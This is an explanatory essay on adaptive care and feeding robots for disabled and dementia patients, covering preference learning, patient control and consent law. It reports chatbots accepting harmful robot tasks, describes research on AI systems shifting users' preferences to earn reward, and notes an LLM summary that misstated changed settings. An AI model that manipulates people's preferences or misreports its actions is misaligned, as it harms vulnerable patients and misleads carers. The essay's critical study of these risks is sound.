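The robot can also make the opposite error and see approval that isn't there. A patient may thank it only out of politeness. Kubota and colleagues note that people with dementia may cooperate more readily with a robot that looks or sounds like a trusted carer, and may do things for it that they otherwise wouldn't. Their "yes" then reflects their trust in the carer, and the robot would be wrong to record it as a liking for the task. Someone who has been fed for years may open her mouth out of habit whenever a spoon touches her lip, whether or not she wants the food.

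A robot that labels patients' emotions can still misread their reactions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) classes sorting people by their current emotion as an impossible task for a robot, because scientists dispute that emotions come in a fixed set of types that can be reliably recognised. That may be too strict for a robot that only needs to notice that something is wrong. But even a robot that correctly labels a patient "unhappy" needs to know what the patient is unhappy about before it changes anything.

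Deliberate signals are easier to interpret, and FEAST, the research feeding system, lets users choose their own mouth gesture as a signal. For involuntary reactions, designers can separate the robot's immediate response from what it records about the patient. The robot should still stop when a patient flinches, but it doesn't have to record that she dislikes the food, the speed or the angle until she has confirmed it or the same reaction has returned under different conditions.

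### When the preference has changed

Kubota and colleagues point out that most methods for learning preferences assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same. This assumption fails in dementia, because abilities decline over months and years and also vary within a day. Late-day confusion, or "sundowning", can bring anxiety and agitation, and lucidity can come and go at other times too.

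Suppose a woman accepts 90% of a robot's offers of music in the morning and 20% in the evening. If the robot makes four of every five offers in the morning, she accepts 76% overall. If it uses one estimate for all music offers, it will predict that she'll accept about 76% of evening offers, when she will accept only 20%. More data won't correct this as long as the mix of morning and evening offers stays the same, because it will only make the robot more certain of the 76% estimate.

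The designer could have the robot keep a separate estimate for the evening, but that estimate would be based on only a fifth of the data. The time of day is also only a rough guide to confusion, since a patient may be confused at two o'clock one day and clear at seven the next. Another common remedy is to discard old data. The home assistant that Aliasghari and Nejat built learns only from the past seven days, which lets it follow a slow decline, but this window still mixes mornings with evenings. A window short enough to follow a bad afternoon would contain perhaps two or three reactions, too few to learn from.

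A robot can also mistake a change in a patient's ability for a change in preference. Kubota and colleagues explain that spoken reminders can work in the early stages of dementia, but that in the late stages they no longer do, and physical cues or sounds suit the person better. For the late stages they built Spoonbot, a tabletop robot that encourages people to eat by miming the action and playing their favourite music. If a patient who used to come to lunch when the robot called her now stays in her chair, the robot might record that she no longer wants lunch, when she may be hungry but unable to understand the spoken reminder.

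Kubota and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A robot makes an error of omission if it fails to adapt, and an error of commission if it adapts in the wrong way. In the lunch example, continuing to call her in the same words would be an error of omission, and no longer offering lunch would be an error of commission. They warn that both kinds can make a robot harder to use, so the patient uses it less, and can lower her confidence in her own mind. That may lead to anxiety or depression, and she may withdraw from friends and family. A patient who can't make the robot understand her may feel that she has lost her independence and dignity.

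They also describe errors caused by missing context, such as self-care advice that ignores a patient's other illnesses. A carer supervising the robot would catch many of these mistakes. But the carer is often the overworked person the robot was meant to relieve, and checking whether an adaptive robot has kept up with changes in the illness adds to their work.

### When the robot learnt from other people

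Belkhale and colleagues tested their robot by having it feed carrots to six people who were not disabled, citing Covid-19 and safety. They had earlier surveyed people with limited mobility, one of whom asked for an arm that moved fast and stayed low so it wouldn't block the view. Disabled people therefore helped set the system's goals but did not test whether it met them.

Their absence matters because some of the study's measures depend on the participants being able to move. The participants showed discomfort by moving back and comfort by leaning in, and a person who can't move her trunk can do neither. A robot that had learnt to watch for those movements could interpret her stillness as contentment. The participants also had an emergency stop button beside them, which is little use to someone who can't move her arms. The planning software treats the mouth as a rigid tube with an elliptical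 opening, a simplification that the researchers list as a limitation.

In *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Sundaresan, Wu and Sadigh (2023) asked 49 people without disabilities, with an average age of 27, to judge a robot that picks up noodles and jelly beans. The participants watched videos of the robot clearing plates, rather than being fed by it, and rated its efficiency, bite size, safety and likeness to human feeding. They preferred the paper's new method to two simpler ones. Sundaresan and colleagues write that the method appeals to "the feeding preferences of real users", but they also say their largest limitation is that they didn't test it with people who can't eat independently. The ratings are useful for comparing ways of clearing a plate, but not for finding what bite size suits somebody who has trouble swallowing.

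Starting with healthy volunteers is practical because they are easier to recruit and can get out of the way if an early prototype goes wrong. The risk is that their preferences become the default, and a patient then has to provide evidence against them before the robot adapts to her. Padmanabha's and Shankar's teams did at least include disabled people in their studies.

A language model brings in assumptions from a much larger group, the people who wrote its training text. Azeem and colleagues asked two models to complete sentences for a robot that knew only one fact about the person in front of it. For how close the person would want the robot to come, one of the models, GPT-3.5, predicted "far" only for an autistic person. It chose a sad expression for people described as blind, mute, paralysed or amputees, and a happy or surprised one for almost everyone else. Many disabled people find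 such pity insulting. A care robot that chose its distance or expression this way would be inferring a preference from a diagnosis, before the patient had reacted to anything.

In a second experiment, Azeem and colleagues told four chatbots that they were controlling a robot with arms and asked them to rate a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful, as acceptable or unacceptable. The chatbots were those available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and HuggingChat running Llama 2. HuggingChat accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or walking stick, from its user.

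The task was to move the mobility aids into a corner, and it didn't mention harm or permission. A carer might reasonably ask for this while clearing a path, which may be why the chatbots accepted it. Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should do it only with the user's permission, because she may be unable to move without the aid. They quote wheelchair users who compare breaking a wheelchair to breaking their legs. A model whose information about rooms comes mainly from descriptions may classify a walking frame beside a bed as clutter.

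Wording also affected other results in the test. All four chatbots rejected the term "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. They had apparently learnt to reject the term without connecting it to the act.

The chatbots rated text in single runs, and no robot moved. The result applies to models from the end of 2023, which their makers have since replaced several times. Anyone who puts a newer model in a care robot can easily repeat the test, and should add instructions that sound like housework but would leave the patient stranded.

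### When the robot caused the reaction

When a patient frowns at a robot's pitying face, the robot counts the frown as more evidence that she is sad. The sensor is accurate and the frown is sincere, but the robot caused it. A robot can also influence what a patient likes and then treat her response as evidence of what she already liked. This is harder to notice because she may seem pleased.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action a score from one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the machine's own actions can change. If the machine collects the person's rating at each step, it is maximising

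U = Rθ₀(a₀) + Rθ₁(a₁) + Rθ₂(a₂) + …

where a₀ is its first action and Rθ₀ is how the person rates actions in their first state of mind, and so on. The machine can raise this total by doing what the person likes. It can also raise it by changing θ, so that the person becomes easier to please.

Their main example is a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The numbers in that example also fit a companion robot. Suppose a man phones his brother every evening, and the robot can start a quiz show at that hour instead. On the first evening he is annoyed, and his reaction is worth −100. By the second evening he is used to the quiz, and each evening from then on is worth +100. Leaving him alone is worth 0.

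| Evenings counted | Start the quiz | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | 0 |
| 10 | +800 | 0 |

A robot that plans for three or more evenings will start the quiz. By the end, every signal it receives will show that the patient enjoys quizzes, and he does. But it would be a mistake to treat this as a taste the robot discovered rather than caused. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which the influence can't be undone. If the person's average rating after the influence is higher than anything the machine could get without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always exert the influence.

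In the table, a robot that counts only one evening leaves the patient alone, but planning less far ahead doesn't prevent influence that brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system keeps serving it. A feeding robot could do something similar by telling a patient that her daughter will visit if she finishes her lunch. The robot gets its reward when she eats, and her disappointment comes too late to affect that reward.

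The robot could instead judge everything by what the man wanted on the first day, in which case it would never start the quiz. But if it first learnt his tastes after he had got used to quizzes, it would keep steering him towards them even when he began to miss his brother. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Asking him again from time to time may not help, because a man kept on quizzes may ask for more.

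Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find fault with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the machine often does nothing. The strictest allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. Under that rule, the man who wants his phone call would veto the quiz, which seems right. But the numbers in the table could equally describe a physiotherapy robot whose patient hates the first session and enjoys the rest, and the same rule would forbid the therapy. They note that their own examples can also be given a different story, with identical mathematics, in which the influence looks welcome. No calculation on the ratings can therefore separate the two cases, so somebody has to decide that losing touch with a brother is a harm and that regaining the use of a leg is a benefit.

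This is an argument from theory and toy examples, without measurements on patients. It also defines influence relative to how the person would have changed if the machine had done nothing. That comparison is especially hard to make in dementia, because the illness itself may cause a man to stop phoning his brother. Carers could get a rough answer by turning off the robot's evening quiz for a week or two and seeing whether he starts phoning again. If he doesn't, they still won't know whether the illness or the robot broke the habit.

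The influence described so far is unintended, but Kubota and colleagues also consider designers who influence patients on purpose. "Dark patterns" are features that trick users into doing something they don't want to do, and social media firms have used them to hold people's attention, sell advertising and collect personal information. Kubota and colleagues fear that care robots will use them too if their makers earn money in the same way. In one of their illustrations, a robot asks a patient to buy a sponsor's meal kit and read out her credit card number, which she does.

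A care robot is better placed than a website to trick a patient. Its physical presence tends to increase trust, and it collects more intimate information. It can also be endearing, and the company selling a home robot called Buddy asked in its marketing how anyone could resist its cuteness. Dementia weakens a person's judgement and ability to communicate, so she is less able to spot a trick or report it. A maker who knows what she wants and needs could also make the robot hard to switch off. In 2021, Kubota and colleagues called dark patterns in robotics largely unexplored, and they gave their examples as warnings about what could happen.

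Even an honest maker can misread the results. A robot that learns a patient's preferences may become so agreeable that she prefers it to people, and its records will show long conversations and frequent smiles. Those records look the same whether the robot has relieved her loneliness or replaced her visitors. Removing the robot for two weeks might show which has happened, but Kubota and colleagues warn that patients who have become too attached to a robot can be distressed when it is removed and may lose the benefit of the therapy.

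## What keeps the patient in control of a robot that adapts?

A robot that learns from a patient's flinches and smiles can misread her, and it can also change what she likes. Both problems shrink if the robot changes only when she asks it to. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that works this way, the one mentioned earlier that lets a user say or type what should be different. It can also hold a drink with a straw and bring a cloth to the user's mouth.

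### Changes made only on request

To find out what people would want to change, the researchers held 90-minute video calls with 21 people who need help with eating. Two of them, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, also belonged to the research team. The other 19 were aged 20 to 62 and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. They watched videos of the robot succeeding with one person and failing with another, then discussed what they themselves would need from it.

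Participants' requests fell into 46 types, and people often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and needed to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals. Another disliked the idea of pressing a switch and then waiting, because it felt like losing control. One participant said the robot should not try to feed someone who has turned to look at something.

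Participants also expected their needs to change, over a day as they tired and over years as an illness progressed. FEAST relies on them to report these changes. By the researchers' count, it can meet 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems. It cannot learn a user's preferences over the long term, so it cannot build up a wrong picture of them, but the user has to think of every change herself. Whitneck found it needless work to make up a full set of requests for each new setting, and suggested that users describe the setting and let the system propose a starting point. That would bring back some guesswork, but the user could see and correct the guess.

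### Rules the patient can read, and limits on them

In FEAST's behaviour trees, each setting has a name and a fixed range. For example, speed can be low, medium or high, and the wait before the robot continues by itself can be set from 5 to 100 seconds.

When a user asks for a change, a language model, GPT-4o, translates the request into edits to the tree. An ordinary program checks that the settings named in the edits exist. If they don't, the model tries again, up to three times. The program then checks each edit against the safety limits. A new value must fall within the permitted range, and the model can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat of the arm from a position the researchers have tested. Finally, the model writes the user a short summary of what changed and what didn't.

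The limits hold no matter how badly the model misinterprets a request, so they are more dependable than telling the model to be careful. When an occupational therapist trying out FEAST asked it to bring the mouth wiper within 3 cm of the face, the system rejected the request.

But limits also take choices away from the patient. Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite, needed the fork to come closer than the 7 cm minimum, and a researcher lowered the limit to 6 cm during the first meal. At a later meal with company, Whitneck set the waiting time to 100 seconds, found this too short for conversation, and planned to set it much longer next time. But Jenamani and colleagues give a range for this kind of setting that ends at 100 seconds. A minimum distance from the face protects the user, but it is hard to see what a maximum waiting time protects. A maker should be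 able to explain each limit and say whom patients can ask when one doesn't suit them.

The program also can't check whether a permitted change is the one the user wanted. Whitneck wanted to press a button at the end of each sip but have the robot's sensor detect the end of each bite. The model applied the button to food, drink and wiping. Whitneck asked the system two questions about its settings and reworded the request until the fifth version worked. The program had accepted the first four because every setting in them was allowed. Howe had a similar problem when he tried to remove the confirmation pages from his screen. One of his requests began with "top", apparently a garbled "stop", and the system turned confirmations on.

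The summaries help users catch such mistakes, but the language model also writes the summaries, and they can be wrong too. The therapist wanted the robot to bring each bite without waiting for an open mouth. Twice the system reported that it would no longer wait for confirmation, but it had only removed a page from the screen. The therapist discovered this by asking whether an open mouth was still necessary. A fixed form listing each setting and its value would be duller to read, but it would show the screen page and the open-mouth requirement as separate settings.

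The patient also has to be able to read the rules when they are needed. Although the researchers designed FEAST around IEEE 7001, a transparency standard, users could open the question page from only one screen. Over six meals, users asked the researchers 20 questions, many of which the system could have answered. At one point Howe had to hold his head still to show that he had finished wiping his mouth, but the wiper kept him from checking the instructions on the screen. He suggested putting a small display on the gripper.

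### Confirming and undoing a change

FEAST has the user confirm movements, but not changes to its rules. Before it brings food to the user's face, it waits for them to confirm on the screen and then open their mouth. It applies a rule change as soon as the change passes the checks, and tells the user afterwards. If it had shown the proposed changes first, Whitneck could have rejected the wrong versions before they took effect. The user can, however, rehearse a new gesture with the robot's arm just outside their mouth and no utensil in the gripper, while the screen shows whether the robot has recognised it.

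Too many confirmations are a nuisance. Whitneck and Howe both soon asked to drop the confirmation pages, though Howe later wanted them back for a meal with company and another in front of the television. FEAST reduces the nuisance by treating ten seconds without an answer as permission to pick up the next bite. This is reasonable for a movement over the plate, but a patient who doesn't answer may be choking or asleep, so the movement towards her mouth needs a positive signal. FEAST requires one by default, but the therapist eventually switched that requirement off with an ordinary request. For some patients, this may be the safeguard that most needs a second person's agreement before it can be removed.

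Howe got his confirmation pages back by making another request, which the model could have misread like any other. A button that restored the previous settings would avoid that risk, and he wouldn't have to remember them. FEAST's users needed a researcher's help to reload the settings from an earlier kind of meal.

Undoing a change is harder in a robot that learns, because the robot stores the setting separately from the evidence behind it. Suppose a feeding robot has learnt from 50 meals that a patient likes a fast spoon, and she sets the speed back to slow. If the robot still uses the data from those meals, it may speed up again within days. She needs one control that locks the setting and another that erases what the robot has learnt, with labels that make the difference clear.

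### Six meals at home

In January 2025 the researchers took FEAST to Whitneck's and Howe's homes for five days. After a practice meal, each ate one meal without distractions, one while watching television, and one with a companion. The food included chicken nuggets from McDonald's, strawberries with whipped cream, and a protein shake, which is Howe's usual lunch.

Howe has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head and neck. He operates a tablet with a device that follows a reflective dot on his nose. The robot normally treats an open mouth as a signal that the user is ready, but Howe would give that signal by accident in conversation. He therefore created his own gesture, holding his mouth open for five seconds. To create a gesture, the user describes it and records a few examples of making it and not making it, and the language model writes a small program to tell them apart. The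 screen showed an accuracy of 83.33% for Howe's gesture. Since FEAST collects between six and ten recordings, the program must have got five out of six right. The same recordings were used to build the program, so the figure is a poor guide to how well it would work over many lunches. Whitneck kept the standard gesture because the robot recognised only a very wide open mouth, so talking didn't set it off.

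At every meal, the two users cleared their plates or ate until they were full. The robot picked up an average of 89% of bites successfully and delivered 93%. On a standard workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, Whitneck averaged 22 and Howe 7, compared with a typical score of 37. Both rated their control over the meal and their independence higher with the robot than with their professional carers. Howe also found that telling the robot what he wanted took less effort than telling his carers.

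The researchers had to intervene 18 times. Eight interventions concerned the web page, seven the hardware and only one personalisation. Four of the hardware interventions came in the first meal, because a marker on the mug handle was damaged. The total excludes some problems that the researchers blamed on their own mistakes, and the six completed meals exclude two with Howe that were abandoned partway. Howe ran out of time during one of these, and the robot arm fell during the other, probably because of a drop in voltage. The arm also fell during one of the completed meals. The researchers say that the robot remained safe and that they tested it thoroughly before continuing. Even so, a falling arm is serious for a man who can hardly move his head, and no personal setting would protect him from it.

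Whitneck and Howe had worked with the team since November 2022 and are co-authors of the paper, so they were rating a system they had helped to design. That makes their criticisms more credible, but their low workload scores may not hold for a newcomer, as Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge. The occupational therapist, who had not worked on FEAST, adapted it to ten imagined situations, preferred the adapted version every time, and rated the ease of adapting it 4.6 out of 5. These results are a partial check, because the therapist knew a great deal about disability but did not rely on the robot to eat.

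### Variable autonomy

Variable autonomy lets the user choose how much the robot does by itself, task by task. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019) tested an older feeding robot with people with motor impairments. The robot had a simple form of variable autonomy, in which the user pressed separate buttons to make it scoop, wipe the spoon and deliver the food.

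*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the user have the robot carry out a whole step, pause it and choose what happens next, or steer the arm directly. An app on the user's own phone or tablet controls the order of the steps and when the robot moves on to the next one. The user can also set the app to continue automatically at certain points.

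Five users with motor impairments and one community researcher, Jonathan Ko, first tried the system in a cafeteria, offices and conference rooms. Each ate a meal of their choice. The researchers explained the basic features but not direct steering or the settings menu. Nanavati and colleagues' counts for each person add up to 47 problems that the six users solved themselves, such as missed bites and mistaken taps, and 24 times that the researchers stepped in. One man accounted for 22 of the 47, partly because full-screen pop-ups in the app kept interrupting him. The other five solved 25 problems and the researchers stepped in 21 times, so those users handled only about half of the problems themselves.

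The users generally felt more in control and more independent with the robot than with a carer. Their usability grades ranged from A+ to F, and the F came from a man who already had another way of feeding himself. A typical bite with the robot took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

Ko then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He is paralysed by an injury high in his neck and controls his phone with a joystick in his mouth. He, too, is a co-author of the research, according to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). He took up the work after his friend Tyler Schrenk died. Schrenk had helped to design the robot and had hoped that using it "would be me feeding me".

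The light in Ko's home sometimes disrupted the robot's face detection so badly that he didn't want the fork near his eyes. In one case the problem was a reflection from his forehead, and a carer fixed it by putting a cap on him. In other cases he steered the fork to his mouth himself, which took many small commands. He then found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, so one button was enough. The researchers had not anticipated this. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in five of the ten meals, and delivered at least 80% by itself in six. Ko made up for its failures by steering, and said it was "weirdly empowering" to eat slowly without getting frustrated.

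Direct steering matters even more in a robot that learns, because it doesn't depend on what the robot has learnt. Even if the robot has a patient's preferences completely wrong, she can still eat lunch by steering it herself.

### A stop signal the patient can physically give

FEAST gives the user an emergency stop button that is fixed within reach and needs very little force, and gives the researcher another. Nanavati and colleagues mount an accessible button near the user. A patient needs some reliable movement to press these buttons. If she has none, the carers and engineers have to find another signal that she can give even when she is tired or frightened or has her mouth full.

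Nanavati and colleagues report that users with voice control or a mouth joystick couldn't operate the app while talking or chewing. A patient who relies on saying "stop" may therefore be unable to say it with a fork in her mouth. During FEAST's home meals, a network fault sometimes blocked commands from the web page, and Howe's nose pointer stopped working at one meal. A stop signal should therefore not depend on the same network or device as the ordinary controls.

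A robot that stops whenever a signal is missing is safer still. A safety program in Nanavati's system checks 60 times a second that the stop button and the force sensor are connected. If the robot receives no "all clear" for half a second, it stops. Designers could treat the patient's own signal the same way, so that the spoon advances only while she presses a switch or keeps her mouth open. Someone with one dependable movement could then use it to advance the spoon and relax to stop the robot. But holding a position is tiring, and a muscle spasm could keep the switch pressed.

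Some safeguards work without a signal from the patient. Nanavati's robot stops approaching the face if it meets more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple. FEAST, which its makers say follows the care-robot standard ISO 13482, has a fork holder that snaps under excessive force. These measures limit injury when the patient can't react in time, but they don't help an unharmed patient who doesn't want the food.

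### When more control is worse

The people in these studies didn't want to control as much as possible. When the researchers showed Ko how the robot mapped the obstacles around him and discussed letting him adjust the map, he told them to automate it completely because just thinking about it made his head hurt. He had also hoped to work while eating, but the robot needed too much of his attention. Whitneck spent part of a social meal watching the countdown to the robot's next action while trying to follow the conversation. A tired patient who has to approve everything may start approving whatever appears on the screen, and then her approvals give her little control.

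Too little control also causes problems. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied what people with mobility impairments prefer in feeding robots. They found that users did not always prefer the robot that did more by itself. They point out that people's preferences and impairments vary and that a robot working by itself makes errors. Both later feeding teams cite the study's finding that a robot is good enough for practical use if it picks up food 80% of the time. Users evidently accept some failures, perhaps more easily if they can correct them.

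Shared control is a compromise in which the user moves the robot and software makes the movement easier. A robot arm can move in so many directions that a person with a joystick has to keep switching between them. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) tests software that offers the directions most likely to be useful at that moment and leaves the user to move the arm. It cites earlier research in which people felt less in control when a robot worked autonomously, and less stressed when they switched to manual mode.

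At a trade fair in Düsseldorf, 24 wheelchair users used this system to take boxes from a shelf and put them in a basket. They steered with a joystick or with smart glasses that tracked their head movements, depending on what they could move, and some also tried large buttons. All of them managed the task within a short time, although 14 had never used an assistive robot arm. This is good evidence that people can learn shared control quickly. It is weaker evidence about daily use because the sessions lasted about an hour, the software already knew where the boxes were, and visitors to a rehabilitation fair are probably more interested in such devices than most patients.

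A patient can delegate a task to a robot without giving up control of it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a study of household robots, participants rated how much they felt in charge of robots with four levels of autonomy. Their ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted by itself and whether a third party had programmed or operated it. They still felt largely in charge of an autonomous robot if they had programmed it themselves. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they wanted more direct control. A patient who tells her robot to choose the bites at dinner parties is in a similar position to someone who programmed the robot herself, but she loses that position if the robot works out the same rule from her behaviour without telling her, even if the rule suits her just as well.

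### Control that depends on other people

Ko expected to use the robot in future only if it didn't make too much work for his carers. He said that if setting it up took too long, they would offer to feed him instead, and that this would be reasonable. His carers also prepared some of the food, refilled the plate and checked whether the robot had dropped anything. *A Community-Centered Design Framework*, based on research with care recipients, carers and other experts, had already argued that designers should treat robot feeding as a service involving a whole community, not only a transaction between a robot and the person eating.

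*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) develops this idea through an ethnography (a study based on close observation) in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. The robot, Nyam, was a modified Obi arm with a camera, a screen and a speaker. Nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severe difficulty moving their upper bodies, each used it to eat yogurt at snack time for five days. Three patients pressed a button for each spoonful, three looked at the robot's sensors, and three combined gaze with speech.

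The robot could do little to make the patients independent, yet they reported feeling better and more autonomous. Vallès-Peris and colleagues conclude that a patient's autonomy comes from the whole network of care, including staff, relatives and the robot. They argue that a robot supports this autonomy when it can adapt to many people and situations, an ability they call its "heteronomy capacity".

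The study makes a good case that a robot's controls are only part of what gives a patient control, but it can't show how much the robot contributed. At least a roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant were with the patient at each observed meal, and curious staff came and went. That attention alone might have raised the patients' spirits. Many patients were also too weak to say much in interviews, so the researchers relied mainly on what they observed.

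Other people can also limit a patient's control. Ko said that without the researchers there, he could have taken a bite every half hour while he worked, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. If carers can easily adjust a robot, they can also adjust it for their own convenience. A nursing aide in a hurry may speed up the spoon and forget to slow it down. The patient should at least be able to see who changed a setting and change it back.

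Most of the people in these studies could state their wishes, so the results do not carry over to people with advanced dementia. The Barcelona study excluded patients with dementia or delirium. Asking for a change, checking a summary and pressing undo all require a patient to know what she wants, understand what the robot is doing and remember how to correct it. Even Whitneck and Howe, who had helped design FEAST, often forgot its settings and which gesture it required. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to learn a gesture or may not know what the stop button is for. Force limits and tested ranges of movement would still protect her, but a carer would have to make the requests and would then control the robot.

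## How can a patient consent to a robot that keeps changing?

Suppose a woman agrees in March to let a robot feed her. By September it brings the spoon faster, watches her face through a new camera and sends her daughter a weekly summary of what she has eaten. She might have welcomed these changes, but nobody asked her about them in March or could have described them all then.

Valid consent has four elements. The patient must have information about what she is agreeing to, have the capacity to decide, be free to refuse, and authorise the care herself, which takes more than not objecting. A robot that adapts makes all four harder to meet.

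### Agreeing to limits

Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, treats informed consent as a precondition of robot care and notes that even a wearable health monitor requires its user to accept terms. Tamir wants patients to learn the robot's purpose, abilities and risks. A maker can explain these on the first day, but it can't list everything a self-learning robot will do six months later. Lovot's maker admits that its engineers can't easily predict all of the robot's reactions. Kubota and colleagues add that patients may over- or underestimate a robot's abilities, which hinders informed decisions about their care.

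The maker can still promise the patient limits, for example that the spoon will never exceed a certain speed, that the arm will touch only her lips, and that no recording will leave the house. She can understand these promises and a carer can check them, so consent to limits is sounder than consent to "personalisation". The limits have to hold whatever the robot learns, as FEAST's safety limits do. They also have to cover combinations of changes, because a patient who has accepted a fast robot and a silent robot hasn't necessarily accepted one that is both.

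### Freedom to refuse after months of use

By September the care home may have given other work to the aide who used to feed the woman. If the robot comes only with the camera and she refuses the camera, she may have to wait for her lunch. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, argues that nobody should pressure patients into using robots, but also expects that poorer people won't be able to choose between a robot and a human carer. Tamir imagines health insurers selling human care at a higher price than robot care. A patient could understand this offer fully and still not be free to turn it down. Makers can ease the problem by offering each change separately, so that a patient who refuses the camera keeps the robot she already had.

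The robot may also influence her answer. Designers make some care robots look human partly so that patients will trust and obey them. Tamir finds that no existing branch of ethics deals with this well. AI ethics is too general, and robot ethics is mostly about the machine's autonomy. Medical ethics covers informed consent but offers little guidance on designing technology. The ethics of care, a theory about relationships between people, assumes a carer who can care about someone. Tamir therefore proposes an "ethics of techno-care", which borrows from all four. Patients would know that a machine is looking after them, hear about the alternatives, and decide separately whether to let it collect health data, whether to let it record video, and whether to let it record sound.

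The same framework permits deception where a patient's wellbeing requires it and the harm to her dignity and autonomy is no greater than a human carer would cause. This is hard to reconcile with informed consent, because a patient who obeys a robot in the belief that it is a person who is fond of her lacks the fact that matters most to her decision. Tamir sees the difficulty and suggests that a patient may need more capacity than usual to see through a humanlike robot, while explaining the disguise could destroy the trust that makes the robot useful. The argument is theoretical, as Tamir acknowledges, and it gives no rule for which changes in a robot require fresh consent.

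### The legal test of capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a patient has capacity unless someone shows that she lacks it. Carers must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. A patient lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to make the particular decision at the time.

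*Mental Capacity Act 2005, Section 3*, lists four abilities, and a person who lacks any one of them is unable to decide:

- understanding the relevant information
- retaining it
- using or weighing it
- communicating a decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe this as a "functional" test, because it looks at how the person makes the decision.

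The details of the test make it easier for people with dementia to consent. An explanation in simple words or pictures is enough, and the patient need only retain the information for a short time. If a woman understands at breakfast that a camera will watch her face, weighs this up and agrees, her decision can be valid even if she has forgotten it by lunch. She still has the right to change her mind, but she can't use it if she has forgotten the camera, so somebody has to remind her that it is there.

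The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. A patient therefore doesn't have to foresee what the engineers can't. But a complete explanation has to include the foreseeable facts that the robot will change, that it will sometimes guess wrong, and that she may find it hard to give up.

Some ethicists would require patients to have more decision-making capacity for riskier decisions. Tamir suggests that consenting to a robot's companionship and monitoring may require relatively little, because the risks to autonomy and privacy are benign. This view seems to understate the risks of monitoring, because a patient can't feel a recording reach her family the way she can feel a feeding robot move the spoon too fast.

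### When the patient cannot decide

The Act then requires a decision in her best interests. The person deciding must consider her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. They must involve her as far as is practicable and, where appropriate, consult her carers, anyone she has named and anyone with legal authority to decide for her. They must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. So if she becomes confused in the evening but could probably decide about a new way of washing the next morning, a carer has little excuse for introducing it that night.

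Section 5 of the Act protects carers from liability for acts of care, as though the patient had consented. The carer must first take reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity, and must reasonably believe, when giving the care, that she lacks it and that the care is in her best interests. A robot has no beliefs, and if it starts a new washing routine because of something it has learnt, the carer who switched it on last month may never have thought about that routine. Parliament wrote the section with human carers in mind, and the cautious reading is that it protects a carer only for changes the carer knew about and had considered.

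The Act sets two further conditions for restraint. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the patient, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint means using or threatening force to do something that the patient resists, or restricting her freedom of movement whether or not she resists. A carer who has a robot press a spoon against the patient's closed lips is therefore restraining her, as is a carer who has the robot block her doorway, even if she never tries to leave.

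### The dispute over the UN convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, by contrast, recognises that disabled people enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make legally valid decisions. Under the Act's functional test, a person can lose the standing to make a particular decision. Article 12 also obliges states to provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

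The UN committee that monitors the convention takes the strict view. In its first General Comment, published in 2014, it called on states to abolish substitute decision-making and replace it with support. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee wants others to act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

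Critics reply that Article 12 contains no such ban. Its safeguards require measures to be proportionate, as short as possible and regularly reviewed by an independent body. These requirements make most sense if one person may sometimes decide for another. Australia and Canada declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decisions. Critics also doubt that support can produce a decision from someone with very advanced dementia, and suspect that a carer who "interprets" her will is in fact deciding for her.

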